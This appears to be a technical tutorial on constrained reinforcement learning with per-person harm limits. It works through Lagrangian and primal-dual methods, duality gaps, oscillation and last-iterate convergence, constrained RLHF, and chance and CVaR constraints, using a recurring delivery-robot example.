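People can sometimes follow a rule they can't easily write down. The safe gap between merging cars, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather. Liu and colleagues' survey of inverse constrained reinforcement learning describes methods that infer such constraints from demonstrations by experts who already obey them. The algorithm first trains a policy on the reward alone. It infers a constraint where that policy goes and the experts do not. It then trains a new policy under the constraint and repeats until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

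Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so most of these methods assume that the reward is known. Even with a known reward, it may not be possible to recover each person's limit. Suppose an expert operates the delivery robot and takes routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This choice is consistent with a limit of 1 for each resident, but also with a limit of 1 for person 1 and a cap of 2 on total harm, with no separate limit for person 2. If route B's reward later rises from 8 to 12, a robot using the second set of constraints takes B on half of its trips, and person 2 suffers twice the harm that the expert would have allowed.

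The designer therefore needs to know that the expert was aware of each person and respected that person's limit. If the expert never noticed person 2, the learned cost will omit person 2's harm. The designer also learns little from demonstrations about actions the expert had no reason to take. If route B had earned a reward of only 1, the expert would have avoided it with or without a limit.

People can also only give demonstrations if they can operate the system, which most bystanders can't. Liu and colleagues mention methods that learn from human interventions or preferences instead. A resident could then compare two possible robot trips without knowing how to drive the robot, but the learned cost would still depend on which trips the designer showed them.

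### Limits that hold at every later state

A standard CMDP limits expected harm only as measured from the start of an episode, so harmless trips can offset harmful ones, as with the robot's two depots. A stricter constraint would limit the expected remaining harm at every point in the episode.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a constraint of this kind. A planner, such as a ride-hailing company, chooses every action. Each action gives one reward to the company and another to the driver, who can quit at any time. Quitting is worth 0, so the company has to satisfy

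u(h, s) ≥ 0 for every history h and state s

where u(h, s) is the driver's expected future reward. In a CMDP, the best policy never needs to remember the past, but here it may.

An example adapted from the follow-up paper by Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, shows why. A driver starts in a bad district or a neutral one with equal probability. Leaving the bad district costs the driver 1, and leaving the neutral one costs nothing. Both districts lead to the same junction, where the company can keep a fare worth 1 or give it to the driver. If the constraint applied only at the start, the company could toss a coin to decide who gets the fare. The company would earn 0.5 on average, and the driver's overall expectation would be 0. But a driver in the bad district would expect to lose 0.5 and would quit. The company can avoid this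 and still earn 0.5 on average by giving the fare only to drivers from the bad district. If it couldn't remember where drivers came from, it would have to give the fare to all of them and earn nothing.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the process and assumes that no state can occur twice. For each state, it computes a frontier, which is the most the company can still earn for each amount u that the driver still receives. At the junction the frontier is 1 − u, for u from 0 to 1. In the bad district the driver loses 1, so the driver's amount falls by 1 at every point on the frontier, and the algorithm discards the points where it is below 0. The only point left is where the driver gets the fare and both sides expect 0. In the neutral district the company can still earn 1, so its average over the two districts is 0.5.

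When several actions are available in a state, the algorithm joins their frontiers with straight lines, because randomizing between actions can achieve any point on those lines. When the next state is random, the algorithm allocates the driver's reward to the states where doing so reduces the company's reward least. Listing an action for every history could take exponential space, so the company tracks only how much future reward it still owes the driver.

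A frontier can have exponentially many corners, so *Planning with Participation Constraints* rounds the frontiers to a grid. If each action earns the company between −1 and 1, the resulting policy earns within ε of the company's best total. The running time is of order m n³ log n / ε, for n states and m actions counted over all states. The follow-up finds an exact optimum in polynomial time by calculating only the parts of each frontier it needs. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

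Both papers cover a single driver whose rewards the company knows. A bystander usually can't quit, but a designer could impose the same kind of constraint on their behalf. Protecting several people would be harder, since each frontier would need a dimension for every person.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

A designer may know how to measure harm but not how much of it a person will accept. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) have the agent learn this threshold. Each time the agent acts, it observes a noisy reading of the threshold for that state and action. Their algorithm, stochastic pessimistic-optimistic thresholding (SPOT), averages the readings from a recent share of episodes, such as the latest half. Old readings drop out as conditions change, but the number of episodes averaged keeps growing, which makes the estimate more accurate.

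SPOT then adds a margin of error, which halves when the number of visits to a state-action pair quadruples. The pessimistic version uses the stricter end of the range, and the optimistic version uses the looser end. Zuo and He write their constraints as floors, but the idea works equally well for limits on harm. Suppose the robot estimates person 1's limit at 1, with a margin of 0.4:

| Version | Limit used for person 1 | Share of trips on route A | Reward |
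|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.6 | 15% | 4.7 |
| Optimistic | 1.4 | 35% | 6.3 |

If the true limit is 1, the optimistic robot exceeds it by 0.4 and the pessimistic robot gives up 0.8 of reward.

Over T episodes, the total reward lost and the total violation both grow roughly as √T. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero, falling about tenfold when the number of episodes rises a hundredfold. The growth rate is the same when the thresholds are known. But the total violation is a net figure, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes that exceed it.

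The set-up also fits some people better than others. The robot learns what person 1 will accept on route A only by taking route A, and it needs a reading each time. A resident who never complains might appear to have a generous limit. The robot also averages its readings, so if a resident can tolerate a harm of 1.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the rest, it will settle on a limit of 1, which is too high half the time. The designer can avoid this by including the type of day in the state.

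### Whom existing methods protect

In much of the research with separate limits, the limits protect the agents that act. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) uses a constrained Markov game, in which several agents share a reward but each has its own cost functions and limits. The agents update their policies one at a time in small steps, and each keeps an estimate of its own costs below its limits. Gu and colleagues prove that, under the exact version of this procedure, the reward never falls and every limit holds at every iteration. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) also gives each agent separate limits. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) instead gives the whole team one shared cost and one budget.

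A pedestrian who isn't a player in the game has no limit of their own in these models. The danger of hitting a pedestrian would be one of the car's costs. A designer could give the car a separate cost for each pedestrian, but the index i in these papers identifies the player who acts rather than the person harmed.

Other research protects social groups, usually by limiting the differences between them. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε on every task. In a simulated river with two groups of swimmers, an earlier algorithm trained for fairness on one task significantly violated the fairness limit on a second, closely related task. Song and colleagues' method kept the gap small on both tasks, but it must start from a policy that is already fair.

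*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) requires parity between two groups at every time step. In one version, both groups must have the same probability of a favourable decision, such as a loan. In another, only qualified applicants in the two groups must have the same probability. The resulting optimisation problems have quadratic constraints and are NP-hard in general, so Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions.

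Parity does not limit how badly anyone fares, and neither does Beckers and colleagues' penalty on unequal harm. A group average can also hide a severe loss to one member.

Very little published work gives each affected bystander a separate constraint in a CMDP. The crowd robot in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* comes close, but all the pedestrians share one limit on the deepest intrusion at each step. This limit protects everyone, because no individual's total can exceed the sum of the worst intrusions, but it is stricter than separate limits of the same size. With a single limit of 1 on the harm to whoever suffers most on each trip, the delivery robot would take route A on a quarter of trips and never take B, for a reward of 4 instead of 5.5.

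*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) distributes risk between road users according to five principles: minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility and setting a maximum acceptable risk. This maximum is close to a limit for each person, but the algorithm plans a vehicle's path and does not train a policy by reinforcement learning. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses a CMDP for several stakeholders. It models city logistics, where the parties have different goals, by making one goal the objective and others constraints.

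*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) finds that developers of sequential decision models generally don't engage with the full range of stakeholders, who are often the best source for both the harm c_i and the limit d_i.

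## How do Lagrangian and primal-dual methods find a policy within every limit?

Once each person has a cost function and a limit, the agent has to find the best policy that stays within every limit. The linear programme from the first section does this exactly, but only if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list every state. In most reinforcement learning problems, neither condition holds. The usual approach is to penalise the agent for harming each person, train it as if there were no limits, and adjust the penalties until the limits hold.

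### A price on each person's harm

Let λ_i, which is never negative, be the price of one unit of harm to person i. The agent maximises the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (V_ci(π) − d_i)

The agent loses reward for harm above a limit and gains reward for staying below it. When the multipliers λ_i are fixed, the terms λ_i d_i are constants, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i, and any standard algorithm can train a policy for it. The penalty w on total harm is the special case in which every λ_i equals w.

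Write D(λ) for the highest value of the Lagrangian at prices λ. D(λ) can't be lower than the best reward within the limits, because a policy that keeps every limit pays nothing and may earn some credit. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this upper bound as low as possible:

min_{λ ≥ 0} D(λ) = min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π L(π, λ)

However many states the task has, the dual problem has only one unknown per person. It is also convex, since D is the maximum of many functions that are each linear in λ, so small downhill steps lead towards the minimum. If π is the best policy at the current prices, a downhill step is

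λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (V_ci(π) − d_i))

where η is the step size. The price of harm to person i rises while the policy breaks that person's limit and falls while there is slack. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy (the primal step) and updating the prices (the dual step).

### Finding the prices for the delivery robot

With multipliers λ_1 and λ_2, the robot values route A at 10 − 4λ_1, route B at 8 − 4λ_2 and route C at 2. Both multipliers start at zero, the step size η is 0.25, and the robot takes the route with the highest value in each round. If it takes A, person 1's expected harm is 3 above the limit and person 2's is 1 below, so λ_1 rises by 0.75 and λ_2 falls by 0.25. Taking B raises λ_2 by 0.75 and lowers λ_1 by 0.25, and taking C lowers both by 0.25. Neither multiplier can fall below zero.

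| Round | λ_1 | λ_2 | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Route | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 2 | B | 8.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 8 | 5 | 2 | A | 9.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | B | 7.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 6 | 3 | 2 | A | 8.25 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B | 6.75 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 | 1 | 2 | A | 7.25 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | C | 5.75 |
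| 9 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B | 6.25 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | A | 6.75 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C | 6.25 |

For seven rounds the robot alternates between A and B while the multipliers rise. In round 8, B and C tie, and in the table the robot takes the harmless route. After round 11 the multipliers return to (2.25, 1.5), so rounds 8 to 11 repeat forever. Breaking the tie the other way changes the order of the routes within the loop, but not how often each one appears.

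The multipliers circle the point (2, 1.5) without reaching it. At that point all three routes are worth 2 and D(λ) = 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is the reward of the best lottery. Its coordinates are also the multipliers that measured how much each person's limit reduces the reward.

### Why the dual problem gives the right value

The difference between the lowest upper bound and the best reward within the limits is the duality gap. For the robot the gap is zero, since both are 5.5. Convex problems usually have no gap, but a CMDP isn't convex in the policy. An example is the robot that turns into a lane with probability p and then cuts across a garden with probability q. One policy always turns in and never cuts across (p = 1, q = 0). Another never turns in, but would cut across if it did (p = 0, q = 1). Neither policy harms the gardener. Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.5, and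 this policy harms the gardener in a quarter of episodes.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is nevertheless zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. Their proof relies on the best achievable reward being a concave function of the limits. Suppose π_1 is best under one set of limits and π_2 is best under another. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so some policy has an occupancy measure exactly halfway between those of π_1 and π_2. Rewards and harms are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy earns the average of the two rewards and satisfies the average of the two sets of limits. The best reward is therefore concave in the limits, which together with the Slater condition makes the duality gap zero.

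For the robot, the best reward is 2 + 2d_1 + 1.5d_2 as long as both limits are between 0 and 2. It is 2 when both limits are 0, 5.5 when both are 1, and 9 when both are 2. The argument fails if lotteries are banned. With both limits at 1, the best deterministic policy earns only 2. D(λ) doesn't change, because some single route is a best response for every λ, so its minimum is still 5.5 and the gap is 3.5.

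The proof covers every possible policy, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for any policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities in each state differ from it by at most ε in total. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_0 + B Σ_i λ_i) ε / (1 − γ)

B_0 is the largest possible reward in one step, B is the largest possible harm, and the λ_i are the optimal Lagrange multipliers after tightening every limit by Bε/(1 − γ). For the robot's single step, the bound is (10 + 4 × 3.5)ε, or 0.24 if ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) would make the bound 100 times larger. Each protected person adds a multiplier to the sum, so a network that is accurate enough for two people may not be accurate enough for two hundred.

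Paternain and colleagues concede that many networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network, however large, can't represent a policy that chooses between a sharp left and a sharp right with equal probability. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best response exactly. With one policy-gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Forcing the agent to treat groups of neighbouring states alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

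The result also depends on one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must stay within its limit under every transition model in a range. The duality gap in this example is positive and closes only when the range narrows to a single model.

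### Why the right prices don't give the right policy

Even with a zero duality gap, fixing the best multipliers and training an ordinary agent may not produce the lottery over routes. At multipliers (2, 1.5), every route gives the robot the same penalized reward, so always taking A scores as well as the lottery.

The tie is unavoidable. The best policy within the limits must be a best response at the best prices, because otherwise another policy would push D(λ) above the optimum, leaving a duality gap. It also can't leave slack for anyone whose price is positive, because the credit for that slack would raise D(λ) above the optimum too. Both of the robot's prices are positive, so each person's expected harm must be exactly 1. A single route causes a harm of either 4 or 0, so only a lottery over routes can give 1, and a lottery is a best response only if all its routes tie.

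With n people, the lottery needs at most n + 1 deterministic policies, one of which is drawn at the start of each episode. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its reward and its harm to each person, the points fill a convex shape in n + 1 dimensions whose corners are deterministic policies. When the Lagrange multipliers are positive, the best responses, including the best policy, all lie on one flat face of that shape, which has at most n dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on that face is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of its corners. People whose limits have slack at the optimum don't add to the number of policies needed. If person 2's limit were 5, for example, the robot would mix only A and B.

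No fixed weights make that mixture the only optimal policy. If the designer sets λ_1 to 1.99 instead of 2, the robot always takes A and causes person 1 four times the allowed harm. With weights of 2.01 and 1.51, it always takes C. Separate fixed weights for each person therefore fail in the same way as the single penalty w. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the multiplier, even at its best value, reduces a CMDP to an ordinary MDP.

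Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure in a task with several steps. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each move with a fair coin is optimal and gives each place a third of the time. The requirements can instead be replaced with a reward of 1 per step at the base and fixed rewards of λ_1 and λ_2 at the sites. If both site rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the maximum possible. If the larger one is above 1, the agent settles at that site permanently. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal. This failure is compatible with the zero gap that four of the same researchers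 had proved two years earlier, because the zero gap concerns the value of the best policy rather than how to find that policy.

### Averaging the policies

In the loop of rounds 8 to 11, the robot chooses A once, B once and C twice, which matches the shares of the best lottery. This is not a coincidence. Each multiplier λ_i is η times the running total of person i's past excess harm, except that negative values are reset to zero, which can only raise λ_i. After K rounds, person i's average excess is therefore at most λ_i/(ηK). λ_1 never rises above 2.5, so person 1's average excess is at most 10/K, or 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 1,000.

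One method saves the policy from every round and draws one at random for each episode. *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, 2023) gives a proof that such a mixture works for a task with one constraint. In every round, the current policy does at least as well as the optimal policy under the current Lagrange multiplier. Summing over all rounds bounds the mixture's lost reward and its constraint violation by the regret of the multiplier updates, which is how much worse they do in total than the best fixed multiplier. That regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks. Getting within ε of both the best reward and the limit takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

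When the policies are neural networks, using the mixture requires storing thousands of networks, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call impractical. Averaging the networks' weights into one network doesn't help, because the result generally doesn't behave like choosing one of the original networks at random.

### Keeping the prices after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a different solution, called state augmentation. They add the Lagrange multipliers λ to the state, so that the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that responds well to any multipliers. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers, and for each it maximises the reward minus the harms weighted by their multipliers. After training, the network stays fixed, but the algorithm keeps updating the multipliers using the harm the agent actually causes.

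The delivery robot would then repeat its four-round loop indefinitely. Its multipliers act as a memory, because λ_1 is high after a trip on A and the robot avoids A until λ_1 has fallen. Person 1 can at least plan around this fixed schedule, which would not be possible if the robot chose its route at random.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, everyone's long-run average harm is within their limit. It also guarantees that the long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B here bounds how far the harm in one step can be from the limit. The proof assumes that the Slater condition holds, that harms are bounded, and that the harm measured between two updates of the Lagrange multipliers is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average. A variant of the theorem replaces the last assumption with a long enough interval between updates.

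In a test that required monitoring four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. On the two-site task, the augmented agent also switched faster than an ordinary primal-dual method because it had already learned how to respond to the new multiplier. The ordinary method's multiplier for one site passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but its policy didn't change until about round 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger.

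State augmentation requires measuring each person's harm for as long as the agent is in use. If a sensor outside person 1's house fails and reports zero harm, λ_1 drops to zero and the robot returns to route A.

Other methods add the harm total, rather than a price, to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two of them. An earlier method gives the agent a reward of minus infinity once the total exceeds its budget, to prevent any violation. The newer one changes the reward by a bounded amount that depends on how the total has moved, which allows bounds on both the lost reward and the violation.

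### Oscillation and error cancellation

Most training returns only the last policy, and the robot's last policy depends on when training stops. After round 9 it always takes B, after round 10 it always takes A, and after round 11 it always takes C. Always taking A or always taking B breaks someone's limit by 3, while always taking C earns a reward of 2. More training doesn't help, because the loop never ends.

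Smaller policy steps don't remove the problem either. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player picks x to raise a product such as xy while the other picks y to lower it. The Lagrangian has a similar structure, with the policy in place of x and the Lagrange multipliers in place of y. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the point (x, y) spirals away from the solution, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far away as when it started.

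Averages can hide all this. Over one loop, the robot's policies exceed person 1's limit by −1, −1, 3 and −1, which adds up to zero. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call this error cancellation. They recommend measuring the strong violation instead, which adds up only the positive excesses. For T episodes and the person who fares worst, it is

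max_i Σ_{t=1}^{T} max(0, V_ci(π_t) − d_i)

By this measure, the robot's loop adds 3 to each resident's total violation every four rounds, or about 750 over 1,000 rounds, while person 1's net violation never exceeds 10. Zuo and colleagues argue that only the strong measure makes sense for automated anaesthesia, because giving a patient too little today does not make up for giving too much yesterday.

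How much cancellation matters for the robot depends on how long each policy stays in use. If the Lagrange multipliers change after every trip, person 1 faces route A on about one trip in four, much as under the best lottery. If each policy runs for a month, person 1 has a month of blocked driveways followed by three clear months. The strong violation per round is the same in both cases, but it is zero for the best lottery because the measure uses expected harm.

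### Making the last policy safe

Ding and colleagues give two methods whose policies converge. The first adds two terms to the Lagrangian, both scaled by a small number τ. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other penalizes large Lagrange multipliers. The best response is then always unique, so the policy and multipliers have a single point to converge to.

The policy at that point slightly exceeds the limits. With τ = 0.1, the robot converges to a lottery of about 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41 for routes A, B and C. The expected harms are about 1.20 and 1.15, both over the limit, because the excess for each person is τλ_i. The designer can reduce τ or aim for stricter limits from the start. The bigger drawback is slow convergence. Getting within ε of the best reward and the limit takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/ε² for the mixture of all policies. Making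 the error ten times smaller therefore takes about a million times as many rounds.

Their second method is optimistic, meaning each update uses a prediction of the other side's next move. In the game with x and y, a simple version replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With the same step size of 0.1, the point now spirals inward, reaching about 0.61 of its original distance after 100 steps. For CMDPs, Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, so the number of rounds needed grows only with a power of log(1/ε).

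This faster rate has stricter conditions. Every state must have a positive chance of being the starting state, and all optimal policies must visit any given state equally often. The constant factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. Both proofs use exact policy values and a single constraint, though Ding and colleagues say that the methods and the theory extend readily to several. In their experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended with a policy that broke its limit. Both new methods ended within the limit, and the optimistic one reached the highest reward. A fourth method, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, didn't oscillate but got much less reward.

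### Safety margins that shrink during training

Training can end with a safe policy and still harm people along the way. Zuo and colleagues' *FlexDOME* algorithm addresses both problems for an agent that has to learn the rewards, harms and transitions as it goes. It combines the two stabilising terms with a safety margin on each limit. In episode t, the agent aims for V_ci(π) ≤ d_i − m_t, where the margin m_t starts wide and shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6).

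Earlier work also used margins, but chose them so that their sum covered the sum of the errors. This isn't enough for the strong violation, since a wide margin in one episode can't make up for an excess in a later one. Zuo and colleagues instead bound the error in each episode and make the margin shrink no faster than that bound, so that after some point the margin covers the error in every episode.

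The resulting strong violation is nearly constant, growing at most as a power of log T. Under the best earlier methods with a guarantee for the last policy, it could grow as T^(6/7). Zuo and colleagues also prove that, after a long enough run with suitably chosen settings, the policy is within ε of the best reward and breaks no limit. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, again ignoring logarithms.

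Keeping people safe during training reduces the reward. If the robot aims for 0.8 instead of 1 for both residents, it earns 4.8 instead of 5.5. The loss of 0.7 is the margin, 0.2, multiplied by the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, 3.5. Over T episodes, FlexDOME's total lost reward grows as T^(5/6), so the average loss per episode falls as T^(−1/6), and a tenfold reduction takes a million times as many episodes. With other methods, the lost reward and the strong violation both grow only as √T, but the convergence guarantees are for an average of the policies.

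The algorithm needs a value for the Slater margin, which it uses to cap the Lagrange multipliers, but it doesn't need a safe policy to start from. The constant bound on total violation includes an initial period when the safety margins may be too wide for any policy to satisfy. The proof assumes the largest possible violation in every episode of that period.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and one constraint. FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero, while the two rival methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margins by 0.00001 because the theoretical ones were too conservative. The results are therefore good evidence that small shrinking margins help, but weaker evidence that the theorem's settings work well.

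### Language models trained under constraints

The same methods now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well while staying close to a reference model. Constrained RLHF adds a second score, usually for harmfulness, and a limit on it.

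Ideally, every response would be within the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that this is too hard to enforce with neural networks, so researchers limit the expected cost over all prompts and responses. Harmless answers to common prompts can then offset harmful answers to rare ones, much as the robot's harmless trips from its second depot offset the others.

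Safe RLHF, a well-known method, trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier on the cost with the usual update. Du and colleagues train only two models. They first train a language model on helpfulness comparisons alone, then use the difference between its response probabilities and the reference model's in place of a separate reward model.

The penalty for straying from the reference model removes the robot's tie. At each price there is exactly one best policy, which gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

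π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. In this setting the right fixed price does single out the right policy. The training can still oscillate before it finds that price, because the Lagrangian remains linear in λ. Li and colleagues show this in a problem with two possible responses, one of which may appear at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30%, which is optimal, but standard primal-dual training keeps moving away from that answer. Their optimistic method converges to it.

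Stability in the last round matters because a developer releases one model, not a random mixture of checkpoints. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy's error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round when policies can be any probability distribution. They assume the Slater condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability. For neural networks, they prove only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

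The experiment used a model with seven billion parameters, a single harmlessness constraint, and step sizes deliberately large enough to destabilise standard training. The optimistic version met the constraint with competitive reward, while standard training ended with worse safety scores. The experiment applied the optimistic correction only to the Lagrange multiplier and trained the policy with PPO, a common algorithm. An automatic cost model, rather than people, produced the safety scores.

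The constraints in this work represent objectives such as harmlessness or factual accuracy. A limit on average harmfulness doesn't protect any particular user, since the model can meet it while concentrating its harmful responses on one kind of user. Using one constraint per person instead of one per objective wouldn't change the algorithm, but each person would need their own cost model, trained on judgements about harm to them.

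Latham and Moharrami (2026) come closer to this in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. They maximise the benefit to a target population while keeping a protected group's average welfare above a floor, and they learn each group's preferences from that group's own comparisons. Comparisons show only which of two responses someone prefers, so adding the same amount to the welfare from every response to a prompt would not change the data. An absolute floor therefore needs a zero point from a source other than the comparisons. The designer can instead require an improvement over the reference model, which the comparisons do determine.

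With one protected group, the Lagrange multiplier is easy to find by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, because raising it never lowers the group's estimated welfare. If the algorithm aims above the welfare floor by the estimation error, the final policy satisfies the constraint with high probability. The paper's experiment used 74,000 comparisons labelled for safety and helpfulness, with helpfulness representing the group's welfare. The estimated shortfall fell from 0.24 to 0.0006, and to zero on new data. However, the experiment used an averaged multiplier and a step-size rule that the theorems don't cover.

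Latham and Moharrami extend some of their bounds to several groups, but not the halving method or the guarantee for the last round. With more than one person, raising one person's λ can increase another person's harm. In the delivery robot example, when λ_1 rises from 0 to 0.75 in the second round, the robot moves from route A to route B, and person 2's harm goes from 0 to 4.

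## How can a limit cover rare but severe harm to one person?

A limit on expected harm allows severe harm if it is rare enough, such as the delivery robot's harm of 4 to person 1 on a quarter of trips. If route A caused person 1 a harm of 400, their limit of 1 would still allow it on one trip in 400. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that could run out of charge on a highway. The chance of that has to be low, which a limit on average cost doesn't ensure.

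A limit on average harm does give a weak guarantee. If a harm is never negative and averages d, it reaches k with probability at most d/k (Markov's inequality). With a limit of 1, a harm of 4 can happen on at most a quarter of trips, which is exactly how often the robot causes it. Lowering the limit to 0.4 would reduce this to a tenth, but it would also rule out a route that caused a harm of 0.5 on every trip, even if person 1 would hardly notice it.

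### Drawing once or before every trip

Expected harm also doesn't depend on how the harms on different trips are related. The robot can draw a route before every trip, or draw once and keep that route for good. Any single trip uses route A with probability 0.25 either way, so a CMDP ranks the two equally. The robot could also follow a fixed rota of A, B, C and C. Over 100 trips, person 1 would notice the difference:

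| How the robot chooses | Average total harm to person 1 | Chance of a total above 150 | Average total in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws once | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| Draws before every trip | 100 | about 0.3% | about 130 |
| Follows the rota | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the robot draws once and keeps that route, the limit holds only before the draw. If it draws route A, person 1's expected harm is 4 on every later trip. If the robot instead draws before each trip, person 1's expected harm on the next trip is always 1, regardless of earlier draws.

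The difference matters for the mixture policies that primal-dual training produces. A developer who picks one of the saved policies at random and installs it permanently draws only once. The residents' limits then hold on average over the possible picks, but the installed policy may still exceed person 1's limit.

### Chance constraints and CVaR

Let L_i be person i's total loss over some period, such as one trip or 100 trips. A chance constraint limits the probability that this loss exceeds a given size ℓ:

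P(L_i > ℓ) ≤ δ

The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction β of outcomes, and a CVaR constraint keeps it under a limit:

CVaR_β(L_i) ≤ d_i

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula for CVaR that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in finance:

CVaR_β(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / β }

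Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. As t rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(L > t)/β, so the sum falls as long as more than a fraction β of outcomes exceed t, and rises after that. The sum is smallest when t is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction β of outcomes. This loss is called the value at risk (VaR), and a chance constraint is a limit on it.

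Suppose the period is one trip and β is 0.1. For the lottery that takes route A on a quarter of trips, t = 0 gives 1/0.1 = 10 and t = 4 gives 4, which is the minimum. The CVaR is 4 because the worst tenth of trips all use route A. If the robot takes A on only 2.5% of trips, the minimum is 0.1/0.1 = 1, at t = 0. A quarter of the trips in the worst tenth then cause a harm of 4 and the rest cause none, so the average is 1.

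The reward is 2 + 8x_A + 6x_B, as before, so each kind of limit leads to a different lottery:

| Limit for each person | Share of trips on A and on B | Reward | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at most 1 | 25% each | 5.5 | 4 |
| Probability of a harm above 1 at most 0.1 | 10% each | 3.4 | 4 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 1 | 2.5% each | 2.35 | 1 |

The CVaR limit is expensive. The robot earns only 0.35 more than it would by always taking route C.

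When the limit covers a longer period, the robot gives up less reward for the same protection. Suppose the CVaR limit applies to each person's total over 100 trips and allows 100. If the robot draws before every trip, it can take A and B on about 18% of trips each and earn about 4.5 per trip. With the rota, each person's total never varies, so the robot can take each on 25% of trips and earn 5.5. The right period depends on the harm. A limit on the monthly total may be enough for blocked driveways, which a resident might accept occasionally, but not for broken legs, because a month of safe trips doesn't make up for one.

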